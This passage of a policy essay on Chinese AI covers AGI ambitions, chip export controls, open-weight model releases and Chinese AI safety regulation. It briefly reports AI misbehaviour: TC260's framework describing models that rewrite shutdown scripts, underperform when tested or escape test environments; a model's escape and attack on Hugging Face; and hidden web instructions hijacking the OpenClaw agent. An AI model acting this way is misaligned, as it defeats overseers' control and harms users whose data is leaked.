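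The best evidence that building AGI is a state goal dates from spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). This is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", software that does many tasks instead of one. A few months later, the party newspaper People's Daily explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both conclude that the leaders meant general-purpose AI.

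That conclusion is a little too reassuring. In the passage that Chan translates, People's Daily also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as drawing inferences as a person does and solving new problems creatively. The article doesn't mention superintelligence or a race, but it describes something more than a versatile chatbot. Hannas and Chang, two China specialists at CSET, begin their list of misconceptions about what they call China's "quest" for AGI with the Chinese term.

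Later policy is more clearly about using AI than about building AGI. The "AI Plus" initiative, for which the government published detailed guidance in 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and administration, and does not mention AGI. It resembles the 2015 "Internet Plus" policy, which tried to spread the internet through the economy. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Countries gain from such technologies by using them widely, so it makes little sense to treat them as a race with one winner.

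The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something China will "explore" developing. It makes firmer commitments to computing networks, better chips and less dependence on foreign suppliers. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. He also notes language about "fierce international competition" and winning "the strategic initiative", and finds striking similarities with the American government's AI plan. Beijing clearly thinks it is competing, but the plan gives no sign that AGI is the goal.

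In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping set out four aims: openness, safe and controllable AI, cultural diversity, and global governance by consensus. He also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. None of these aims commits China to reaching a particular level of AI capability by a set date. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, interprets the speech as implicitly rejecting an arms race. But Xi was addressing foreign delegates the day after 29 countries founded an AI organisation based in Shanghai, and a leader might talk this way to such an audience whatever he was planning at home.

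The American government would not clearly pass the same test. President Trump's 2025 action plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, but his adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Another adviser, David Sacks, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which is also a contest over adoption. Official vocabulary is a poor guide too. The Commerce Department's announcement of new export rules, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), calls AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". If a Chinese ministry had used that phrase, many Americans would have read it as proof of a race.

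### Money and computing power

American and Chinese companies differ much more in their spending than their governments do in their documents. In early 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or $17.5 billion a year. This was the largest such investment by a private Chinese company. In 2024, Google spent $52.6 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Amazon $77.8 billion. The Bank of China's AI support programme is worth about $28 billion a year, but that also covers robotics, new materials and manufacturing.

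The money set aside specifically for AGI looks smaller still. After the Politburo meeting, the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, about 1% the size of the largest American clusters at the time.

Some of this evidence is out of date. In April 2025, ChinaTalk's sceptic cited the main startups' valuations, none above $3.3 billion, as evidence that investors did not believe in Chinese AGI. This excluded DeepSeek, which then had no outside investors. The argument no longer holds, given Z.ai's stock-market value and DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026. Chinese founders can no longer complain that nobody will invest in them, though American companies still spend far more.

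The sceptic also made a stronger argument, that China lacked belief in AGI rather than chips. It added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper for several clusters of 100,000, yet nobody brought them together. But a million Chinese chips are not equivalent to a million of Nvidia's best. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and that training at the frontier still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rented through partners abroad. The chips may also have been scattered for reasons other than disbelief in AGI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand.

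### How chip controls hide intentions

An outsider who sees only a laboratory's products may be unable to tell whether it is trying to build AGI. Suppose one laboratory has no interest in AGI, and another badly wants to build it but can get enough chips for only one large training run a year. The first builds cheap, efficient models and looks for customers in industry. The second does much the same, because efficiency lets it do more with its chips and sales fund the next run.

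Some of the evidence against a race is ambiguous. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that China's focus on adoption suits its strengths, such as strong industry and plenty of specialised data, and that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money. This is a good explanation of Chinese behaviour, but a country that wanted to race and lacked the means would behave the same way.

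The problem is about to get worse because an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Until then, they could rent Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. Suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already serving such companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

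The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For each chip, this is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3, performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units, so about 750 of them reach the limit. Even V3's famously cheap training run used 2,048, almost three times that number.

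Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter that size.

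If these predictions are right, Chinese laboratories will release fewer large models in 2027 and work more on improving small ones. Someone counting releases could conclude that the laboratories had lost interest in frontier models, though their plans from before the rule suggest otherwise. Companies that want Washington to lift its controls may exaggerate the harm, but Z.ai's missed release is at least consistent with what the sources described.

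In January 2026, Washington loosened its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for sales to China with case-by-case review. Chan argues that a government racing to build AGI would have quickly let in as many H200s as it could. Beijing instead allowed some imports while protecting demand for Chinese chips. This choice is better evidence than any policy document because Beijing itself was limiting the supply, so a shortage cannot explain it.

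This is stronger evidence against a short race than against a long one. A government that expected the contest to last ten years might accept weaker models now in exchange for chips that Washington could not cut off, and that choice looks prudent after the November rule.

The leading companies instead went abroad to rent Nvidia's best chips and planned models with trillions of parameters. Companies that want to be at the frontier but can't get enough chips would behave this way.

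### Projection or concealment

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University makes the best-known case that the race is an American projection. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he writes: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He argues that the strong versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is among American companies. He and Loke add in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI soon, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. (Loke is therefore not a second, independent witness when she reads Xi's speech the same way.)

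One example of the self-interest he describes dates from 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument works well against the idea of a state-led race, but less well against the idea that Chinese companies are racing. Eddie Wu's talk was not an American projection, and a lab can try to catch up with OpenAI without encouragement from Beijing.

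People who think public documents understate Chinese ambition can point out that governments do not normally announce their most sensitive programmes. China built its first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite through a secretive national effort, and Xi still praises that kind of mobilisation. ChinaTalk's believer suggests that officials avoid talk of a race so as not to alarm Washington. Some public evidence also hints at an interest in AGI. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and called it a commanding height in competition between great powers. Beijing and Chongqing have institutes devoted to general AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treats the city's real-world AI experiments as part of a "march to general AI". On this reading, the focus on applications is a route to AGI, which anyone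 looking only for giant language models will miss.

The evidence for a hidden national programme is much weaker. *Gwern on creating your own AI race* quotes a podcaster who met investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024 and then said that there were national plans to keep China from falling far behind in the race for AGI. He did not name anyone, and keeping China from falling far behind is a more modest goal than winning. Chan adds that if Beijing wanted to hide a plan to win, it would probably stop its most famous founders from talking about AGI in public.

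The two sides also use "race" to mean different things. Five months after arguing that Beijing was not racing to AGI, Chan described a "race between the U.S. and China" in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). He meant a contest over whose models people use and who gains from them, so both statements can be true. China can also pursue frontier models and wide adoption together, as Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI*.

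### What would settle it

The most useful evidence is how Beijing allocates its chips, because a shortage limits the total supply but does not determine who gets chips first. Huawei's new Atlas 950 cluster, which links up to 8,192 chips, is a good test. Its full version was due in the last quarter of 2026. Paul Triolo, who saw it in Shanghai, expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecoms operators and laboratories that need all-Chinese equipment.

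| What to watch | If Beijing is racing to AGI | If adoption comes first | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large Huawei clusters | Go to the strongest laboratories for training | Go to many users across industry and government | Triolo expects mostly state-linked users |
| Private data centres | The state takes them over and pools their chips | Alibaba and Tencent keep control | No sign of a takeover when Chan wrote in February 2026 |
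| Nvidia imports, when allowed | As many as possible | Limited, to protect Chinese chipmakers | Limited in early 2026 |
| The best Chinese models | Foreigners lose access | Beijing keeps promoting them abroad | Restrictions reportedly under discussion in July 2026 |
| Official plans | AGI gets a budget and a deadline | AGI remains something to "explore" | "Explore" |

Access to the best models is the only area where the evidence may increasingly suggest a race. Graylin and colleagues cite Reuters and Financial Times reports that officials were considering limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, although laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to close theirs. Even if imposed, such limits would be ambiguous evidence of a race, since a government might also use them to keep hacking tools out of foreign hands.

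A clear change in these signs would show that Beijing had started to race, but not that it had been racing all along. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling if Washington cuts off chips because it believes the story and Chinese leaders then decide that they have to race. A Chinese crash programme could therefore prove the original assumption only if it began before the chip controls did.

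## Why Chinese developers release their weights

Training a frontier open-weight model now costs around $200 million, according to an estimate cited in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India. A developer that publishes the weights lets other companies run the model and charge for it, so it gives up the easiest way to earn that money back. American companies rarely publish the weights of their best models. When Chinese companies do, many observers look for a hidden reason and often attribute the decision to the Chinese government.

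### What they publish and what they keep

Meinhardt and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree. Under Kotasthane and colleagues' strict definition of open-source AI, a developer has to release its training code and data as well as the weights, so that others can rebuild the model from scratch. Chinese developers usually publish the weights and a technical report, which let others run and alter the model but not check what went into it.

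| Developer | Leading models with published weights | Licence | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1, V4 Pro | MIT (R1) | No flagship so far |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | MIT with an added condition (K2) | Its main models before K2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | MIT (GLM-5.2) | Its 2024 flagship |
| Alibaba | Most Qwen models, including Qwen 3.8 Max | Apache 2.0 (Qwen 3) | Qwen 3 Max, the strongest Qwen 3.6, Qwen 3.7 |
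| MiniMax | M1 | Apache 2.0 | Its main models before 2025 |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large, Hunyuan-A13B | Tencent's own | Hunyuan TurboS |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | Apache 2.0 | Earlier Ernie models |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS | Apache 2.0 | Doubao, and its leading image and video generators |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that let anyone use, alter and sell software with almost no conditions. Tencent's licence is narrower and does not cover the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with an added condition that any product using the model must display its name if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

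According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot began asking outside companies that host Kimi K3 for a share of their revenue, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.8. A plain MIT licence would not entitle either company to a share. Anyone can still download these weights, but the terms are less generous than R1's.

Alibaba's record is the most uneven. It sold the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its paid interface and also kept Qwen 3.7 closed. On 19 July 2026 it promised to open the next version, and it then released the weights of Qwen 3.8 "Max". So the claim that China gives away its best models is true of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in recent years, only sometimes true of Alibaba, and false of ByteDance, whose Doubao models are closed.

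The published models have spread widely, though it is hard to know how widely. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, Chinese open models' share of traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by late 2025. This figure covers only one marketplace, although Kotasthane and colleagues call it a share of global usage. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT's app and people who run Qwen on their own machines, so the global share could be higher or lower.

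Download counts have a different bias, because an automated system may download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that serves a million customers may download it once. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025. Qwen alone has passed a billion. Counts of the models that others have built from Qwen range from 100,000 to more than 200,000, but most of these may have hardly any users. Named adopters are firmer evidence. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and security, Singapore's national AI programme and Rio de Janeiro's city government have each built a model on Qwen.

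### Whether Beijing planned it

Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, make the fullest case that open release is a national strategy. Published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to a model. They let developers worldwide improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. They also carry influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries adopting the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. Another article on Lawfare compares this with the earlier contest over Huawei's telecoms equipment, and argues that a country gains lasting power if others build on its models.

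These are good reasons for Beijing to welcome open weights, but they don't show that Beijing caused developers to release them. Kotasthane and colleagues, who count prestige among China's motives, acknowledge that there is no evidence of state involvement in DeepSeek's breakthrough. Official enthusiasm came afterwards. ByteDance has kept Doubao closed without visible punishment. In July 2026, the chair of a ministerial meeting in Shanghai issued a statement asking governments to respect companies' choices in such matters. In 2025 Tang Jie of Z.ai wrote in People's Daily that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs".

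The best evidence of government pressure is the date of Alibaba's promise, two days after Xi Jinping praised openness at the World AI Conference. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* names the speech as the likely reason. But a rival's success would explain the timing just as well. Moonshot had released K3, the most admired open model in the world that week, only three days before the promise. Alibaba's own technical staff had also argued for full release, according to Chinese press reports from January.

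Kotasthane and colleagues add an economic version of the argument. Beijing keeps household savings inside state-owned banks, which gives Chinese companies cheap capital to spend on price wars. This may help explain how a company can afford to give a model away, but not why it chooses to, since ByteDance operates in the same economy and chose differently. Kotasthane and colleagues also suggest that training is cheap enough for companies to give models away easily, citing DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1. That figure leaves out the cost of V3 and is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of $200 million for a model in 2026.

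### What the companies stood to gain

Z.ai and Moonshot are the most useful cases because both changed their minds about releasing weights. Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said in an interview that R1 changed the leadership's thinking by showing that a company could become famous through an open model and still earn something from its API, the paid interface to the model. He also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". Customers who use an API send their data to the developer, which they can avoid by downloading the weights.

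In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said it would probably be irrational to open-source a leading model and that laggards might do it "to stir things up". By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2's weights, and Yang said the decision mixed technical belief with market tactics. He said releasing them did not improve the base model but helped Moonshot find customers, such as a startup that wants to train its own legal assistant.

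Yang had in effect predicted that Moonshot would close its models once it caught up, and that has roughly half come true. K3 came closer to the American frontier than any earlier Kimi model. Moonshot still released its weights, but this time it wanted a share of revenue from the companies hosting it.

American chip controls already applied in 2024, when both companies kept their best models closed, so a shortage of chips cannot by itself explain why they opened them a year later. Kotasthane and colleagues reject the shortage explanation altogether. They distinguish between the chips needed to train a model, which is one large job, and the chips needed to serve it, which increase with the number of users. A company without enough chips to serve its users might publish the weights so that others will. But Chinese cloud providers reportedly have idle capacity. They also argue that if shortage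 were the cause, Alibaba should publish the fewest models, because it has more computing power than any other Chinese company, yet it publishes the most.

The argument about Alibaba depends on counting all its models equally, regardless of which ones it held back. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but sold the strongest versions of several generations only through its own cloud. ByteDance, which is far richer than any startup, keeps Doubao closed. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have less computing hardware and publish the weights of their best models. This is fairly close to the pattern that a hardware shortage would produce.

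Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after K3's launch, and idle capacity elsewhere in China was not much help. Two journalists who toured Chinese laboratories in May 2026, quoted in Lawfare, heard basically the same complaint from every researcher, that they had too little computing power to train and run models. But a company can choose openness without any shortage, as Meta did when it published its Llama models while owning one of the world's largest stocks of chips. For a startup such as Moonshot, a shortage mainly means that it loses less by letting other companies serve customers it can't serve itself.

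Another theory is that Chinese companies publish weights to drive down American companies' prices. A free model that is good enough for most work makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge a lot. But a startup would pay the whole cost of training while every competitor of OpenAI shared the benefit, so the theory explains a government's motives better than a startup's. In the Takshashila paper, the venture investor Kai-Fu Lee offers a less aggressive version. He says Chinese companies can't win with closed models, so they share their work and learn from one another, as in a study group. In 2023, the analyst Kevin Xu had already described openness as a way to erode competitors' advantages. He said the same of Meta, and few people thought government involvement was needed to explain Meta's choice.

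Research culture also matters, at least inside the companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. Founders often make such statements, but other staff have described actual disagreements over release. According to an article in The Strategist, technicians at Moonshot said in May 2026 that their researchers favoured open release because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. Cheung and Wang report a similar split at Alibaba, where the technical team wanted to release the weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. This disagreement may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's technology chief.

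Liang controls DeepSeek, so he can act on a belief in openness that Alibaba's managers would have to justify to shareholders.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argues that open models help the company commercially because they increase demand for training and running models, and Alibaba sells computing power for both. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who build on free Qwen models, but a revenue figure can't show which customers came because of Qwen. The cloud business also gives Alibaba a reason to keep its best model closed, because customers who want it then have to rent it from Alibaba. Webster thinks this is the most likely explanation for Qwen 3.6. Since the cloud business can explain both opening and closing a model, it is not much help in predicting which Alibaba will do next.

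The demand for a revenue share is better evidence of why developers release their weights than anything executives have said. It makes sense for a company that wants the fame and trust an open model brings, can't serve every user itself and needs money to build the next model. It is hard to reconcile with the view that the weights are a gift to developing countries or part of a campaign to drive prices to zero.

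### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 when the American government restricted its export, but Moonshot could not withdraw K3 because it had released the weights. Once people have copied a model's weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can take them back, see who has them or make users install a fix. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still limit the damage, but only at certain chokepoints.

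Chinese specialists worry about this too. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the concern in May 2026 at a round table held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Huang Li, whose research is part of a major state-funded project, wants a "negative list" of models that companies may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. After K3's release, a discussion at Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) covered both the new security risks of open models and their value as global public goods.

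Gu also sees a security benefit in open weights, and describes them as infrastructure that affects sovereignty. A ministry or bank that relies on an American closed model sends its data abroad and can lose the service at any time. A Chinese closed model keeps the data in the country, but its owner could still cut off access. Only a government that has the weights can run a model entirely offline and train it on classified material. An outsider who thinks of security only as keeping dangerous things secret will miss this reason for releasing weights.

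An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because the United States, the only adversary able to run them on a scale that would threaten China, already has stronger models. Webster similarly argues that an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. Both arguments concern threats to the Chinese state and are less reassuring for a hospital or a small company, whose attackers may need only a few rented machines. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests.

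The time left to prepare may also be short. UK AISI warned, in a passage Clark quotes, that today's frontier hacking skills "may become accessible without the same safeguards" before long. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably. If a regulator wrongly clears a closed model, its developer can correct the mistake, but an open model will already have spread around the world.

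All of this applies equally to American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Chinese releases attract more concern in 2026 partly because they are the strongest models anyone can download.

### The crackdown that observers kept predicting

Since R1 appeared, observers have repeatedly predicted that Beijing would end open release. In July 2026 that seemed about to happen. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese officials had met domestic AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the officials also discussed treating theft or leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and CNAS notes that the options went as far as a ban on public release. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on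 AI models and chips* describes one proposal that would have limited foreigners' downloads of weights but not their online access. The next day, Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that the rules might soon change.

Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi called for "open source and openness" in his Shanghai speech, and many commentators took this as settling the question the other way, which was also a misreading. The slogan (*kaiyuan kaifang*, 开源开放) dates from China's 2017 AI plan, years before the debate over language model weights. The Strategist found that state media have used it for cloud computing, data sets and, as recently as March 2026, chip designs. Xi's next point was about risk awareness, security and control. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

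In August, Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, responded to the repeated predictions. He argues that Beijing can stop a company from publishing weights whenever it likes, so officials must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. He suggests three reasons they might have. Open models are unlikely to help dissidents much, because reaching many people in China means going online under one's real identity and under close surveillance. Chinese computer systems were already vulnerable to American spies. And since Chinese models lag behind American ones, officials can expect any new kind of disaster to happen in the United States first, which would give them time to react.

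Webster's final point is that people ask why Beijing has not banned open release only because they expected it to. He compares them to the American scholars who spent decades asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. He suggests it might be better to study how Chinese politics works than to keep explaining why it does not work as predicted.

Two months later, on 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export restrictions. A company needs a licence to export a "restricted" technology and may not export a "prohibited" one. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presents the change as routine and aimed at no particular country.

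| Under the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Large models trained on "core" state data; agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; generation of malicious code |
| Restricted | Large models trained on "important" data; agents above a set level of performance; discovery of software vulnerabilities; some AI chip designs |
| Not covered | Use through an API, website or app; technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers |

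The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains the logic: a foreigner who installs a Chinese model on a server abroad receives the technology, while one who uses it online does not. The controls would matter only until a model is published, so K3, which is already public, falls outside them.

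Its successor might not, because the draft also sets thresholds for large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) relays the list that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gave on 22 October: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The training limit is generous, at about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, but K3 exceeds the size limit with 2.8 trillion parameters. Which models fall under the top-ten rule will depend on whose ranking officials use, because the rankings disagree.

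Companies already have to register certain transfers while the ministries prepare the final rules; public comments closed on 15 November. According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within six days and received the right to publish models and license them abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download while the draft was pending. Neither fact looks like the start of a ban. Concordia AI's October briefing, *What China's new AI export controls really mean*, is subtitled "spoiler: not the end of open weight". In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke likewise thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop open releases but is not doing so now.

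The draft weakens Webster's comparison with democracy. China did not democratise, but it has begun to control the export of models, so the expectation of limits had some basis. Limits were also under discussion in China, where Chen Bing of Nankai University had proposed three tiers at the round table in May. Companies would register ordinary open models, submit frontier ones to a security review and export controls, and in principle keep those that bear on national security closed. The October draft resembles his proposal. Cheung and Wang had described this approach in August and expected it to gain support, so an assessment written in Washington from Chinese legal debates proved a good guide.

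Webster's criticism holds up much better against people who predicted an outright ban. They mistakenly assumed that a government that values control could not tolerate open weights. Webster wrote that officials would step in when the risks outweighed the benefits, and that they had milder tools than a ban, which fits the draft well. The Trivium China Podcast similarly describes Beijing as weighing competitiveness, cybersecurity and control against one another.

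Most of these predictions had no date, so they could not be proved wrong. In August 2026, however, Kotasthane and colleagues expected graduated restrictions to begin around late 2028, and the draft appeared about two months after they made that prediction. The next test may be Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, which at about 3 trillion parameters would exceed the size limit. If Z.ai publishes the weights under a simplified licence, the new system will have proved fairly permissive. A further delay would be harder to interpret because Z.ai is also short of chips, and an observer who expects a crackdown could easily mistake a delay caused by that shortage for a sign of one.

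## What Chinese developers do about safety

A developer that publishes its weights can't repair the model afterwards, so it has to do its safety work first. Outsiders see little of that work in China. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. That is a poor record, though the count probably includes many small models that pose little danger, and Thorbecke gives no American figure for comparison. The analysis also covers only what companies publish, and Chinese developers send much of their safety paperwork to a regulator that doesn't publish it.

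### What the law requires

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must assess the model and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the test in 2024 and turned it into a national standard the next year. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, harm to people's legal rights (such as privacy), and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

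The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, tests the model on a random 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, which include questions about China's political system and history. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every political question.

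This test is demanding, but it measures little besides what a model says. A model could answer every question acceptably and still be able to find a flaw in a bank's software and write code to exploit it.

Other binding rules apply after launch. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and video with both a visible mark and one in the file's metadata. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Separate rules from November 2025 require companies that run networks to report serious cyber incidents, in most cases within four hours. Binding rules also cover AI companions, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A company might have to report a cyber incident if its model broke out of a test and into somebody's server, but probably not if the model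 only deceived its testers.

China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the clause creates no detailed obligations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has instead preferred to steer the industry through guidance that TC260 updates every year.

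### What *anquan* covers

The filing test assesses *anquan*, a Chinese word that can mean either "safety" or "security". On the cover of a single document, TC260 translates it as "security" in its own name, as part of "cybersecurity", and as "safety" in the title, "AI Safety Governance Framework". ChinAI's translator writes "safety/security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to signal new priorities, but the institute's name in Chinese could have stayed the same.

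The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and either translation can mislead. Chinese chatbots must pass an *anquan* assessment that consists mostly of questions about prohibited content. Someone who reads "safety assessment" may picture tests of whether a model would help build a weapon, and conclude that China is strict. "Security assessment" suggests protection against hackers. Readers who assume *anquan* means only censorship may also ignore Chinese documents on *anquan* that discuss models escaping human control.

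Government agencies also use the word broadly in their everyday work. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned about OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer, because hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (Chinese users had nicknamed the program a lobster), which also warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the manual got more than a million views on one social network. An English speaker would divide these warnings between cybersecurity and information control, but the ministry could treat them as one subject.

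A better translation won't settle the whole disagreement. China Media Project argues that key parts of the official view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre makes a chatbot safer for the Communist Party without making it any safer for users.

### The national framework

TC260 published the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025. The Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting, and research institutes and companies took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

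TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers ordinary faults such as invented facts and biased training data. It also lists export controls as a supply-chain risk, blaming "certain countries" for cutting off chips and software. But much of the document would be familiar to a safety researcher in London or San Francisco. It warns of models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. One box describes models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep running, deliberately did badly when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The last case resembles an OpenAI model's escape and attack on the company Hugging Face. Graylin and colleagues say that incident sharpened the debate in the United States.

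The committee is fairly even-handed about open and closed models. It notes that outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards, but also that anyone can weaken an open model's and the developer can't update every copy.

Version 2.0 had already dealt with human control, as Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, so Thorbecke overstates the change in writing that the new version explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. The new version differs partly in its detail and partly in its backing from China's top leadership. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2026 passage in which Xi Jinping called for "measures to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international agreement to restrain AI and so has reason to look for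 encouraging signs. Two months after Xi's call, TC260 put the same four measures, in the same order, into one of its five principles.

The same chapter makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and the framework is voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 is not binding, but added that it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. The filing test similarly began as a committee document and later became a national standard.

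The standards currently lag behind the framework. A TC260 report on AI agents proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, but focuses on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. An earlier standard on AI emergencies barely addressed the most severe risks, according to AI Safety in China.

### Promises and institutions

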